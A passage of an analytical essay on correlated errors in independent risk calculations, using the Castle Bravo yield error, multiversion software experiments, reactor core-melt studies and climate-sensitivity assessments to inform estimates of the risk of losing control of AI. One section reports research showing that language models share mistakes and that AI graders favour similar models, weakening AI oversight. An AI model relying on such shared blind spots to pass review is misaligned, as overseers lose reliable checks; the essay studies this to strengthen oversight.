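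The usual explanation is that the designers misjudged the fuel, which contained two forms of lithium. They expected lithium-6 to contribute to the explosion but supposedly assumed that lithium-7 would do nothing. Ord repeats this account and argues that the designers made a serious mistake even though they had spent longer on their problem and knew more about fusion than the scientists who studied ignition. He therefore doubts that the chance of a major error in the ignition calculations was below 1%.

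Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, say that the lithium explanation is false. Modern computer codes at Los Alamos, where they work, show that lithium-7 added little to Bravo's yield. Because this contradicted the accepted story, they asked Livermore for an independent check, and Peter Rambo got similar results with that laboratory's own codes. Bates and Chadwick suspect another weakness in the original calculation, perhaps in the equations describing how the bomb's materials behave under extreme pressure and heat, but they think the real reason may never be fully understood.

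Livermore's check makes their conclusion more credible, though outsiders can't easily repeat the check because the details of the bomb's design are secret. The two laboratories may also rely on some of the same nuclear data, so they could still share an error.

The false explanation is an example of sources agreeing without being independent. Bates and Chadwick found it in internal Los Alamos documents and in popular histories, one of which quotes Harold Agnew, a later director of the laboratory. It was plausible because scientists had known little about lithium-7 before the test, and between March and July 1954 their estimate of how readily it produces tritium, a fusion fuel, rose more than sixfold. The writers of the popular histories repeated the story without recalculating the yield, so a reader who found it in several books might have wrongly taken each one as confirmation.

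Ord's warning doesn't depend on whether lithium caused the error. Bravo's yield was two to three times the prediction, and the ignition report's minimum safety factor of 1.6 would not have covered an error that large. This shows why Konopinski, Marvin and Teller needed to exaggerate the danger, which they did deliberately. The comparison is somewhat unfair to their report, because Bravo's designers were instead trying to predict what would happen.

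Bates and Chadwick mention no second team that calculated the yield before the test, so Bravo doesn't show that recalculation failed. A second team might have caught the mistake. But if the mistake was in the equations for the bomb's materials, and both teams had taken those equations from the same source, they would probably have agreed on the wrong yield.

### Twenty-seven programs

An experiment to measure how often people working separately make the same mistakes needs many solutions to one problem and a way to recognize the wrong ones. The computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran one and described it in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Engineers had proposed making critical software safer by having several teams write the same program separately, expecting that the teams' mistakes would rarely show up at the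 same time.

Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program for a simplified missile-defense problem. The students all used the same specification but did not work together. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million randomly generated inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs, roughly ten times as many such inputs as independent failures would have produced. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed. Some students had mishandled the same awkward piece of geometry, even though they had never discussed it and many of them were at different universities.

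Separate work was still useful, because on most of the inputs where one program failed, all the others were right. But multiplying the programs' failure rates together would not accurately predict how often they fail together. Students solving a small geometry problem are not much like experts assessing AI, but the basic reason the students' mistakes overlapped probably applies to experts too. People tend to go wrong in the harder parts of a problem.

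### What a shared flaw costs

The benefit of a second calculation depends heavily on this overlap. Suppose two teams each have a probability p of making a flawed argument, and a share s of those flaws would affect both teams. The probability that both arguments are flawed is approximately

P(both flawed) = s × p + ((1 − s) × p)²

The first term covers flaws that the teams share, and the second covers separate flaws that happen to occur together. If p is 1% and the teams share no flaws, the chance that both calculations are flawed is 0.01%. If they share 30% of their flaws, it is about 0.3%, or 30 times higher.

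The table applies this to the earlier example, in which a report calculated a risk of one in a billion and the total risk with one team was about one in a million.

| Share of flaws in common | Chance that both arguments are flawed | Total risk after two teams agree |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | One in 90 million |
| 10% | 0.11% | One in 9 million |
| 30% | 0.30% | One in 3.3 million |
| 50% | 0.50% | One in 2 million |
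| All | 1% | One in a million |

The second team reduces the total risk about ninetyfold with no overlap, but only a little over threefold with an overlap of 30%. Adding more teams prone to the same flaws then achieves almost nothing, because the total stays at about one in 3.3 million even with a hundred of them. Finding one team that works differently would help far more.

Shared flaws have a smaller effect when the calculated risk is high, as it is in most estimates for AI. In the earlier example of a 10% calculated risk, an independent second derivation lowered the total risk from 19% to just under 13%. If the teams share 30% of their flaws, the total falls only to about 14%.

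These figures may still overstate the value of a second team's check, because separate mistakes usually lead to different answers, which alert both teams to a problem. So once two teams agree, most of the remaining doubt should be about what they share, such as their data and assumptions.

### When AI does the calculating

Two rivals might each use AI models to draw the event trees, estimate the inputs and look for errors. There is evidence that choosing models from different companies does less to make the work independent than one might hope.

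*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has four options, two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers would match only a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture tended to make more similar mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when both their companies and architectures differed.

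*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes were becoming more similar as the models became more capable. When one model graded another's answers, it favored models that resembled itself. An AI reviewer may therefore be least likely to object to an argument containing a mistake it would have made itself.

The models in both studies are now old, and answering test questions is very different from assessing the risk of losing control of AI. But if the trend has continued, the best models, which rivals would choose for such an important calculation, are also the most likely to repeat one another's errors.

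Before relying on matching results, rivals could give both teams, along with any AI models they use, a set of risk problems with known answers and count how often both teams make the same mistake. Knight and Leveson could count shared mistakes because they had a reference program. Nobody has a reference answer for the risk of losing control of AI, so the practice problems would have to come from better-understood fields, and the teams might well share more mistakes when estimating AI risk.

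## Do separate calculations agree? Reactor safety studies

Between 1975 and 1990, government teams, academic physicists and the nuclear industry estimated how often the core of a power reactor would melt, or reviewed one another's estimates. They had far more data than anyone has about losing control of AI, yet some of their estimates differed by a factor of ten or more.

### One in 20,000

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission began a study of the danger that power reactors posed to the public. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, directed it, and about 60 people worked on it over three years, mostly at the commission's headquarters. The commission had a stake in the result. Its chairman had told Congress that the study would inform recommendations on the Price-Anderson Act, which limits the industry's liability for accidents.

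The final report came out in October 1975, after a new agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), had taken over reactor regulation. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually known by its report number, WASH-1400, put the probability of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year.

Reactors of the type Rasmussen's team studied had run for only about 200 reactor-years, and no core had melted, so the team could not estimate the probability of a melt from the operating record. They used event trees to follow thousands of possible accidents from an initial failure to a melted core, and fault trees to estimate how often each safety system would fail. The fault trees were based on data about pumps, pipes and valves, and about mistakes by operators and maintenance crews. The team relied on judgment for many steps, but unlike most people who offer a p(doom), nobody on the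 team guessed the final probability directly.

The table shows the principle with invented numbers, for a reactor that can melt in only three ways.

| Initial failure | How often | What else has to go wrong | Frequency of melting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plant loses outside power | Once in 5 years | Backup generators fail (1 in 100), a steam-driven pump fails (1 in 50) and nobody restores power in time (1 in 4) | 1 in 100,000 per year |
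| A small cooling pipe breaks | Once in 1,000 years | Emergency cooling fails (1 in 100) | 1 in 100,000 per year |
| The main water supply stops | 3 times a year | The backup supply fails (1 in 10,000) and operators can't improvise another (1 in 10) | 3 in 100,000 per year |

Multiplying along each row and adding the results gives five in 100,000, or one in 20,000.

The total can be badly wrong even if every number in the table is right. Suppose the analysts forgot about fires, but once in 1,000 years a fire damages so many cables that the core has a one-in-ten chance of melting. Including fires would triple the total.

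The analysts might also miss a connection between two failures. In the first row, they assume that the steam-driven pump fails one time in 50 whether or not the generators have failed. If the same maintenance mistake can disable both, the pump might fail half the time when the generators do. That row alone would rise to 25 in 100,000, five times the original total. Engineers call these common-cause failures.

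Rasmussen's team admitted that they could not prove they had included every possible accident, but thought it unlikely that they had missed one that would significantly change the total. They estimated that their probabilities could be off by a factor of five in either direction, which for core melting gives a range from one in 4,000 to one in 100,000.

### What the reviewers found

The American Physical Society's *Nuclear reactor safety* appeared in April 1975, between the draft of WASH-1400 and the final version. Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, led the dozen physicists, chemists and engineers who wrote it. They noted that power reactors had an excellent safety record, but said reaching the necessary level of confidence would take more research than the government had planned. Hans Bethe, who had dismissed the danger of atmospheric ignition three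 decades earlier, sat on the committee that oversaw their work.

The public and politicians mostly read the more reassuring executive summary of WASH-1400. WASH-1400 put a person's chance of dying in a reactor accident at one in five billion per year, and calculated that 100 reactors were about as likely to kill 1,000 people as a meteor was. Congressman Morris Udall wrote to the NRC about his misgivings. In July 1977 the NRC appointed a review group, again under Harold Lewis, that included both past critics and past defenders of WASH-1400.

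The *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) endorsed event trees and fault trees after a year's work, but found serious flaws in how Rasmussen's team had used them. Its most vivid example was a calculation of the chance that three neighboring control rods, which stop the chain reaction, would all fail.

A single rod failed about once in 10,000 attempts. If the rods failed independently, all three would fail together once in a trillion attempts. Rasmussen's team took this as the lowest plausible probability. For the highest, they assumed that whenever one rod failed, there was a 1% chance that all of them would, which gives one in a million. They then took the geometric mean of the two:

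P = √(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

Nothing about control rods justified this choice of average. The ordinary average of the same two numbers is about 500 times higher. The lower number was also absurd, because it excluded the common-cause failures that the calculation was supposed to cover. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind".

Lewis and colleagues preferred a later analysis by NRC staff, which was based on a real failure. During a test at an American-designed reactor in Germany, the system for rapidly shutting down the chain reaction had failed. The staff counted this as one failure in 659 reactor-years of American and foreign experience. From that, Lewis and colleagues estimated that such a system would fail about six of every 100,000 times a reactor needed it, which is four to five times the WASH-1400 estimate.

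The reviewers also objected that Rasmussen's team had analyzed only two reactors in detail and applied the results to 98 others without allowing for the extra uncertainty. One of the two had an automatic pump shutoff that cut the calculated chance of a meltdown after a certain kind of failure by a factor of ten, but many of the other 98 lacked one.

Even so, Lewis and colleagues could not tell whether Rasmussen's estimate of one in 20,000 was too high or too low. His team had given operators too little credit for improvising in an emergency, which raised the estimate, but had probably also underestimated common-cause failures, which lowered it. The reviewers could not weigh these errors against each other. They were certain only that the uncertainty was larger than a factor of five, and they did not offer another figure. One of them, Frank von Hippel of Princeton University, doubted that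 the method could show with high confidence that melts were much rarer than the short operating record already implied.

Researchers on the industry's side were willing to say whether WASH-1400 had overestimated or underestimated the risk. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) had published its own reviews of the study. In *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, analysts at the contractor Science Applications argued that the average in WASH-1400 was most likely 12 times too high, but also that the error bars were too small by a factor of 13. Lewis said on *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of the television program The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that he believed Rasmussen also agreed that the uncertainty was understated. People with opposite views of the danger could therefore agree that the risk was known less precisely than WASH-1400 had implied.

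On January 18, 1979, the NRC withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the executive summary and declared the estimate of overall risk unreliable. In 1975 its chairman had called the same estimate objective and meaningful. Stephen Lewis (1979), a lawyer for the NRC's staff, sent the new statement to the parties in a Kansas licensing case, along with a survey of how the staff had used WASH-1400. According to the survey, the staff had often mentioned the study but had seldom relied on it for a licensing decision, and only three uses needed reconsidering. The NRC still kept the study's method, known generally as probabilistic risk assessment, and called for its wider use.

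### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, ten weeks after the NRC's statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its main water supply. A relief valve then stuck open, operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

American reactors of this general type had run for 432 reactor-years by the end of that year. If the true rate of melting was one in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of exactly one melt in that time was about 2%. If the true rate was one in 1,000, the chance was 28%. Someone who had thought these two rates equally likely should then have favored the higher one by about 13 to one. This is strong evidence, though not proof, against WASH-1400's central figure, and weaker evidence against the upper end of the range.

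The accident at Three Mile Island supported other parts of WASH-1400, which had identified unplanned shutdowns, small coolant leaks and human error as important sources of risk. All three played a part in the accident. Only six months earlier, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this finding. The public had paid far less attention to the ranking of dangers, which might have helped to prevent the accident, than to the estimate of total risk.

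Robert Minogue, who directed the NRC's research office, wrote in *Interim Research Information Letter 136* (1983) that analysts could have foreseen the sequence of system failures but had no good way to model the operators' mistake. A fault tree can easily include an operator's failure to act, but in this case the operators took a wrong action that made a manageable fault much worse.

### The German study

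In August 1979 West Germany published its own reactor risk study. *Basic aspects and results of the German risk study* describes a detailed analysis of one large reactor, which the analysts used to represent 25 units at 19 sites. Their results agreed with the American ones within the stated uncertainties.

In some respects, this was independent confirmation from another country. Birkhofer explains in *The German Risk Study for Nuclear Power Plants* that the analysts did not simply transfer the American results, partly because German plants differed considerably in design. They had to examine different equipment and sites, so they had a good chance of finding out if WASH-1400's figure depended on some peculiarity of the two American reactors.

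The German analysts were much less likely to discover a flaw in the method, because the government had instructed them to apply the American methods as far as possible. GRS, Germany's reactor safety organization, later confirmed that this first phase of the study had largely used WASH-1400's basic assumptions as well as its methods. The German study could therefore have repeated any mistake in how the Americans handled common-cause failures or operators' errors.

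Agreement within the uncertainties is also an easy test to pass. If two estimates each have an uncertainty of a factor of five, their ranges overlap until the central figures are 25 times apart. By that standard, any German figure between one in 800 and one in 500,000 would have been compatible with the American one in 20,000. Lewis and colleagues thought the real uncertainty was larger, which would make the test even easier. If AI companies gave honestly wide ranges for the risk of losing control, those ranges would also overlap easily, so negotiators would need to look at how far apart the central figures were as well as whether the ranges overlapped.

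### Two readings of the same incidents

Lewis and colleagues had recommended analyzing real incidents that might have led to major accidents. Minarick and Kukielka (1982), in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, did this for Oak Ridge National Laboratory. They screened about 19,400 reports that plant operators had filed between 1969 and 1979 and identified 169 incidents as precursors. For each, they estimated how likely the remaining safeguards were to fail too.

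They calculated that American reactors had suffered severe core damage at a rate of 1.7 to 4.5 per 1,000 reactor-years, 34 to 90 times the core-melt frequency in WASH-1400. The comparison is not quite fair, because a core can suffer severe damage without fully melting. Duke Power, an electric utility, told the NRC that this difference accounted for about a factor of ten.

Minarick and Kukielka also worked for Science Applications, the contractor whose analysts had concluded that WASH-1400's estimate was most likely 12 times too high. So one group at the company had found the danger to be much lower than Rasmussen's team thought, and another had found that it had been much higher.

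According to the NRC's summary of the study, three incidents made up most of the estimate: Three Mile Island, a 1975 cable fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama, and a 1978 mishap with a light bulb at Rancho Seco in California that cut power to some of the plant's instruments.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body, had a team reassess the most important precursors. In September 1982, INPO concluded that the Oak Ridge figure was about 30 times too high. The table shows how, according to Minogue, the two analyses treated the three main incidents, and the resulting frequencies.

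| | Oak Ridge | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | 100% chance of severe damage | Counted as 27% |
| Browns Ferry fire | 39% | 0.36% |
| Rancho Seco | 25% | 0.036% |
| Severe damage per 1,000 reactor-years, all incidents | 4.5 | 0.76 |
| The same without these three incidents | 0.8 | 0.12 |

The 27% for Three Mile Island looks strange, because the core there was severely damaged. INPO got this figure by spreading the accident over about 1,500 reactor-years worldwide, instead of the 432 American reactor-years that Oak Ridge used. That would be reasonable if INPO had also looked for precursors in the extra reactor-years, but Minogue complained that it had not.

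The much larger disagreements over Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco concerned what would have happened next. INPO's team gave operators more credit for improvising, and counted equipment that Oak Ridge's simplified event trees left out. It also thought Oak Ridge had overestimated the failure rate of the backup water supply by a factor of five, and that of another safety system by a factor of nine. But INPO left out failures to shut down the chain reaction and breakdowns in long-term cooling, and including them would have raised its figure.

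The two teams were partly answering different questions. Minarick and Kukielka estimated how dangerous reactors had been between 1969 and 1979, whereas INPO accounted for repairs and improvements that plants had made since. Reactors could have been dangerous in 1975 and much safer in 1982, so both teams may have been right.

The factor of 30 was misleading. According to Minogue, INPO had apparently reached it by setting Three Mile Island aside, adding up the probabilities it assigned to the other important incidents, and comparing the sum with Oak Ridge's. But many of those incidents were failures that operators had found during tests, with no accident under way, and he argued that these should not count toward an accident frequency. When he compared the frequencies themselves, Oak Ridge's were four to seven times INPO's.

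In one comparison, he removed most of the differences in method by putting each team's failure rates through the same conventional event trees for one type of reactor. Oak Ridge's rates gave 6.7 severe accidents per 10,000 reactor-years, and INPO's gave 1.5. The apparent thirtyfold gap shrank to a little more than fourfold, though Minogue conceded that one of INPO's assumptions about backup cooling might increase it to tenfold.

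Neither side was neutral, since INPO represented companies that would benefit from a low figure and Minogue's office had sponsored the study he was defending. He still reported plenty of criticism of the study, some of which had led Oak Ridge to correct it.

The most revealing correction came from Dairyland Power, which ran a small reactor at La Crosse, Wisconsin, and pointed out that Oak Ridge had misunderstood some of the reactor's safety systems. Oak Ridge accepted this and cut its estimate of the chance that one incident there would have led to severe damage from 1.8% to about 0.012%. Reviewers at the University of Maryland had checked the study's calculations and found no systematic errors. Dairyland could find this error because it knew how the plant worked. After all the reviews, Oak Ridge lowered its overall estimate only modestly, to between 1.3 and 3.5 per 1,000 reactor-years.

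The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, asked for a published explanation of why Oak Ridge and INPO had reached such different answers. The committee thought the answers depended so much on subjective judgment that considerable differences would probably remain even if both teams used the same detailed event trees. Minogue's comparison somewhat supports this view.

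### Ten teams and one water system

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre at Ispra, Italy, deliberately set up the kind of comparison that Oak Ridge and INPO had produced by accident. In a series of exercises, several teams analyzed the same reactor equipment and then compared their answers. *European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis* describes the second exercise, in which ten teams worked on a common set of problems about the backup water supply of the Grohnde reactor in Germany. They had to identify, model and quantify failures that depended on one another, the kind that had given Rasmussen's team so much trouble with the control rods.

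The organizers wanted to find out how uncertain such analyses were, and eventually to arrive at procedures that everyone would accept. Both aims are sensible, but shared procedures make the uncertainty harder to measure. Once ten teams have adopted the same procedure, their answers will tend to converge even if the procedure is poor. The spread of their answers before that is usually a better guide to how much they don't know.

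Suppose ten teams estimate how often a backup system fails, and their first answers run from one in 100 to one in 10,000. They discover that only some of them counted a shared power supply as part of the system. After they agree to count it, the answers run from one in 100 to one in 1,000. If the power supply belongs in the analysis, the teams have made progress. If they then all adopt one formula for common-cause failures and the range shrinks to between one in 300 and one in 500, the estimates may be no more accurate, because nobody has learned anything new about how the system fails.

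This suggests that rivals calculating AI risk should first agree on the event, the period and the safeguards, then let each team use its own method until both have recorded a first answer. Oak Ridge and INPO did almost the opposite. They started with the same incidents but disagreed about the period and which repairs to include.

### Who trusted the results

The NRC prepared NUREG-1150, its successor to WASH-1400, much more openly. The study covered five plants, including Surry and Peach Bottom, the two that Rasmussen's team had analyzed. The NRC published a first draft in February 1987, received extensive criticism, and substantially changed both the analysis and the report in response. It published another draft in 1989 and put that through two peer reviews before issuing the final version in 1990. Rasmussen served on the NRC's review committee, as did members from EPRI and the UK Atomic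 Energy Authority.

The final version gave explicit uncertainty ranges for each plant and reported both means and medians. WASH-1400 had given medians, which were lower than the means, and some readers mistook them for means and thought Rasmussen's team had predicted fewer failures than it had.

The NRC also warned readers to treat any core-damage frequency below one in 100,000 per year with caution because of the method's remaining uncertainties. It acknowledged that analysts had discovered kinds of failure that Rasmussen's team had been less aware of, such as leaking seals on the pumps that circulate cooling water through the reactor. Some members of the Lewis group had admitted in 1978 to a "nagging uncertainty" that something new would turn up. But analysts had also discovered new ways to recover from an accident, so the omissions did not all make the estimated risk too low.

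American regulators came to rely heavily on this kind of analysis, which the NRC says now plays a major role in regulation alongside engineers' judgment. Opponents of the industry were harder to persuade. In 2000 the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* called the assessments incomplete and inaccurate, and accused the NRC of using them to justify cutting safety margins. The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards met a representative of the organization and reviewed its criticisms in *Union of Concerned Scientists Report, "Nuclear Plant Risk Studies"*.

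In June 2015, a party to the license renewal hearings for Indian Point, a nuclear plant north of New York City, submitted a copy of WASH-1400 that included the executive summary the NRC had disowned 36 years earlier. Opponents and supporters of a plant can argue over a risk estimate for decades without either side accepting it.

Experience has been slow to show which estimate was best. In May 1981, the *Nuclear Technology* paper *WASH-1400* compared the predicted core-melt frequency with the records of commercial and US Navy reactors, and argued that the prediction could not be too low. In June 1982, Minarick and Kukielka used operating records to argue that the danger had been many times higher.

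The records were too short to show which estimate was right. If Three Mile Island was the only severe accident in INPO's 1,500 reactor-years, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about one accident in 59,000 reactor-years to one in 270. That range includes WASH-1400's central estimate, INPO's estimate and Oak Ridge's revised estimate.

Since then, cores have melted at Chernobyl in 1986 and in three reactors at Fukushima in 2011. With Three Mile Island, that makes five meltdowns in roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. This rate is at the upper end of the range that Rasmussen's team gave and well below Oak Ridge's estimate for the 1970s. The comparison is rough, because a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima and Chernobyl was a Soviet design that the Americans had not studied. The record also took about half a century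 to accumulate, and nobody could compile a similar one for a permanent loss of control of AI, which could happen only once.

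## Does agreement among calculations persuade opponents? Climate assessments

Reactor analysts never settled on one answer. Climate scientists have come much closer to one on climate sensitivity, which is roughly how much the Earth would eventually warm if carbon dioxide in the air doubled. They have worked on this number for decades, long enough for us to see whether their agreement persuades the people who least want to believe the result.

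### Two models and some judgment

In July 1979, nine scientists led by the meteorologist Jule Charney of MIT met for five days at Woods Hole, Massachusetts. The White House's science office had asked the National Academy of Sciences for an independent assessment of the studies predicting that carbon dioxide would warm the planet. Charney, Arakawa and colleagues, in *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, started with a simple equation:

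ΔT = ΔQ / λ

Here ΔT is the warming, ΔQ is the extra heat that doubled carbon dioxide traps, about 4 watts per square meter, and λ is the extra heat that the planet sheds for each degree it warms. If only the temperature changed, λ would also be about 4, and the warming would be 1 °C. But warmer air holds more water vapor, which also traps heat. That halves λ and doubles the warming to 2 °C. Melting snow and ice then uncover darker surfaces, which absorb more sunlight. Allowing for these effects, the panel estimated the warming at 1.6 to 4.5 °C, with 2.4 °C a likely value.

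They could not work out from the equation what clouds would do, so they relied mainly on three-dimensional computer models of the atmosphere. They had five results from two groups, and only one of the results had been published. Syukuro Manabe's group, at a government laboratory in Princeton, had calculated warmings of about 3, 3 and 2 °C with different versions of its model. James Hansen's group, at NASA in New York, had calculated 3.5 and 3.9 °C.

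The panel's range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C came from these results plus judgment. Charney and colleagues thought that Manabe's models probably underestimated some effects that amplify warming and that Hansen's overestimated them. They therefore took Manabe's lowest result, 2 °C, as a lower bound and the result from the more realistic of Hansen's runs, 3.5 °C, as an upper bound. They then subtracted 0.5 °C from the lower bound as a margin for error and added 1 °C to the upper bound because they were less sure about high clouds. They described the bounds from the models as "at best informed guesses".

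The two groups had built their models independently, and the panel learned a lot from the differences. For example, Hansen's model let clouds push much higher into dry, stable air than Manabe's did. When Hansen's group tried Manabe's rule in one of its own models, much less water vapor reached high altitudes, which helped the panel judge the direction of each model's error. Hansen (2024) recalls in a draft memoir that Charney was happy the models disagreed, because he could then examine how different assumptions affected the answer. But both models ignored the heat that ocean currents carry, so comparing them could not have exposed an error from that source.

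### The physicists' version

JASON, a group of scientists who advised the US government, had already tried to calculate the warming in a study for the Department of Energy in the summer of 1978. In *The Long Term Impact of Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide on Climate*, MacDonald, Abarbanel and colleagues (1979) admitted that the specialists who briefed them knew far more about the field than they did. The JASON group built its own simple models from basic principles. Two models that considered only radiation gave 2.8 and 3.8 °C. A third, which also accounted for heat moving from the equator toward the poles, gave 2.4 °C.

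JASON and Charney's panel came close to independent recalculation, although both consulted the same climate modeler, Lawrence Gates of Oregon State University. All three JASON results fall within the range that Charney's panel published a few months later.

But the panel found a serious mistake in JASON's work. In an interim report, MacDonald and colleagues had calculated that doubled carbon dioxide would trap 6 to 8 watts per square meter, which is 1.5 to 2 times too much. If their 2.4 °C depended on that figure, correcting it alone would have lowered their estimate to between 1.2 and 1.6 °C. JASON's answer would then have been reasonable partly by luck. MacDonald had been encouraged that a wide variety of models gave similar results, but models can give similar results even when one of the inputs is wrong. Charney and colleagues caught this error because they examined the heating separately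 from the final temperature.

Two other calculations soon put the warming at only about 0.25 °C, below the panel's range. According to Physics Today, these findings caused enough concern that the Academy felt some urgency about reassessing the question. A second panel, led by the meteorologist Joseph Smagorinsky, reviewed the same issues for the National Academies and kept the range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C. Four decades later, Nicholls (2019) judged in *The Charney Report* that Charney's panel had predicted climate change accurately.

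### Nineteen models

By 1990 many more groups had models. Robert Cess of the State University of New York at Stony Brook and his colleagues compared 19 of them in *Intercomparison and interpretation of climate feedback processes in 19 atmospheric general circulation models*. The participants came from institutes in Leningrad and Beijing as well as the United States and its allies, so scientists from rival states were openly comparing their answers before the Cold War ended.

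Researchers changed the sea surface temperature in each model, as a stand-in for climate change, and measured the response. The most sensitive model was about three times as sensitive as the least, and most of the variation came from clouds. Low clouds cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, while high clouds tend to warm it by trapping heat. Most individual clouds are far too small for a global model to represent, so each group had written its own approximate rules for them.

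Six years later, Cess and Zhang's *Cloud feedback in atmospheric general circulation models* found that newer models agreed much better about the net effect of clouds, but still differed substantially about its components. Suppose that clouds in one model add 1.5 watts per square meter by reflecting less sunlight and remove 1 by letting more heat escape. In another, they remove 0.5 by reflecting more sunlight and add 1 by letting less heat escape. Both models have a net effect of 0.5, so someone who compared only the totals would miss their disagreement about what clouds do.

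The models did not keep converging either. The 2024 paper *Network-based constraint to evaluate climate sensitivity* reports that the models used for the 2021 assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, produced a wider range of estimates of climate sensitivity than the previous generation had, with a higher upper end.

### Family resemblance

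Even if all the models had agreed, it would have been hard to know how strong that agreement was as evidence. RealClimate (2018), a blog by climate scientists, warns that models with matching results may share an error or may really be the same model.

In *Climate model genealogy* (2011), Masson and Knutti grouped climate models by the similarity of their simulated temperature and rainfall patterns. Models from the same institution strongly resembled one another, as did models that shared a version of the same atmospheric component. In a sequel, *Climate model genealogy: Generation CMIP5 and how we got there* (2013), Knutti and his colleagues found that most new models were closely tied to their predecessors and that some groups exchanged code and ideas. They warned that this dependence "largely goes unnoticed".

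*Climate Model Code Genealogy and its Relation to Climate Feedbacks and Sensitivity* (Kuma, Bender and Jönsson, 2023) reconstructed the ancestry of 167 models and identified 12 main families. When the averages were adjusted to keep large families from counting too heavily, part of the difference in climate sensitivity between the last two generations of models disappeared. Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2019) point out in *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* that modelling groups also read the same literature and test their models against the same data. Rewriting all the code from scratch would therefore not make the groups fully independent.

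A simple formula shows why this matters. If n models have errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two have a correlation r, their average is only as reliable as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent models. With 30 models and a correlation of 0.3, that is about three. Doubling the number of models to 60 raises it only from 3.1 to 3.2. The real correlations are harder to pin down, since nobody knows the models' true errors about a future climate.

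### Evidence that can fail in different ways

In 2013 the IPCC still gave Charney's range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C, but assigned it a probability of at least 66%. Scientists later narrowed the range by combining kinds of evidence that were unlikely to be wrong for the same reason.

*An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, 2020) is the most thorough attempt. The 25 scientists, including Knutti, spent four years on it, according to their account in Carbon Brief, *Why low-end 'climate sensitivity' can now be ruled out* (2020). They first chose a single definition of sensitivity, because they thought vague or differing definitions had caused some of the apparent disagreement in earlier work.

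Their three kinds of evidence were knowledge of physical processes (such as how clouds respond to warmth), the warming since the 19th century, and the climate of the distant past (both the last ice age and periods warmer than today). For each kind, they worked out how well the evidence fitted every possible sensitivity, then multiplied the results. A sensitivity of 1.5 °C might be consistent with one kind of evidence, but anyone who believed in it would have to explain away all three. The combined calculation gave a 66% probability that sensitivity is between 2.6 and 3.9 °C.

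The multiplication is valid only if the kinds of evidence are independent, so Sherwood and colleagues searched for errors that could affect more than one kind. Some of these errors would partly cancel out. For example, if doubled carbon dioxide traps more heat than scientists think, that would lower the estimate from recent warming and raise the one from prehistoric climates.

Errors are dangerous when they push two estimates in the same direction, and Sherwood and colleagues found one serious candidate. The tropical oceans have warmed in a pattern that the models did not fully predict. If this pattern is a lasting response to carbon dioxide and not a temporary fluctuation, the estimates from physical processes and from recent warming are both too high. When they allowed for this shared error, the 90% range from those two kinds of evidence alone widened only slightly, from 2.2–6.9 °C to 2.1–7.4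 °C, because most of the uncertainty in each estimate was unrelated to the pattern.

They could not search for errors that nobody had imagined, so they also repeated the main calculation with each kind of evidence left out.

| Evidence used | Range with 66% probability |
|---|---|
| All of it | 2.6–3.9 °C |
| Without physical processes | 2.4–4.1 °C |
| Without recent warming | 2.3–3.7 °C |
| Without past warm periods | 2.5–4.0 °C |
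| Without past cold periods | 2.6–4.1 °C |
| Without any past climates | 2.6–4.6 °C |

The lower end stays above 2 °C in every row, so no single mistake in the evidence is likely to make a very low sensitivity plausible again. The upper end depends more on evidence from past climates. It also depends on the starting assumptions, since treating all sensitivities as equally likely beforehand raised the range to 2.8–4.5 °C. AI companies could test their own agreement the same way, by removing one kind of evidence at a time and checking whether their estimates still match.

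In 2021 the IPCC adopted a best estimate of 3 °C for climate sensitivity, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C and a very likely range of 2 to 5 °C. It reported the models' own sensitivities for comparison but did not use them directly as evidence. Zhou, Dou and colleagues, most of whom work in China, have since reached a similar view from observations of ice in clouds (*Observational constraints from global ice-phase fraction indicate moderate climate sensitivity*, 2026).

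Not everyone accepted the narrower range. Skeptical Science's *Climate Sensitivity* discusses a reply to Sherwood and colleagues by Nic Lewis, an independent researcher who has long argued for low estimates. Lewis combined the same kinds of evidence with different statistical choices and some different inputs, and put the most likely sensitivity at a little over 2 °C. The disagreement is small compared with those among the reactor studies, and readers can find out which assumptions cause it because both sides published theirs.

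### A converted skeptic and an unconverted one

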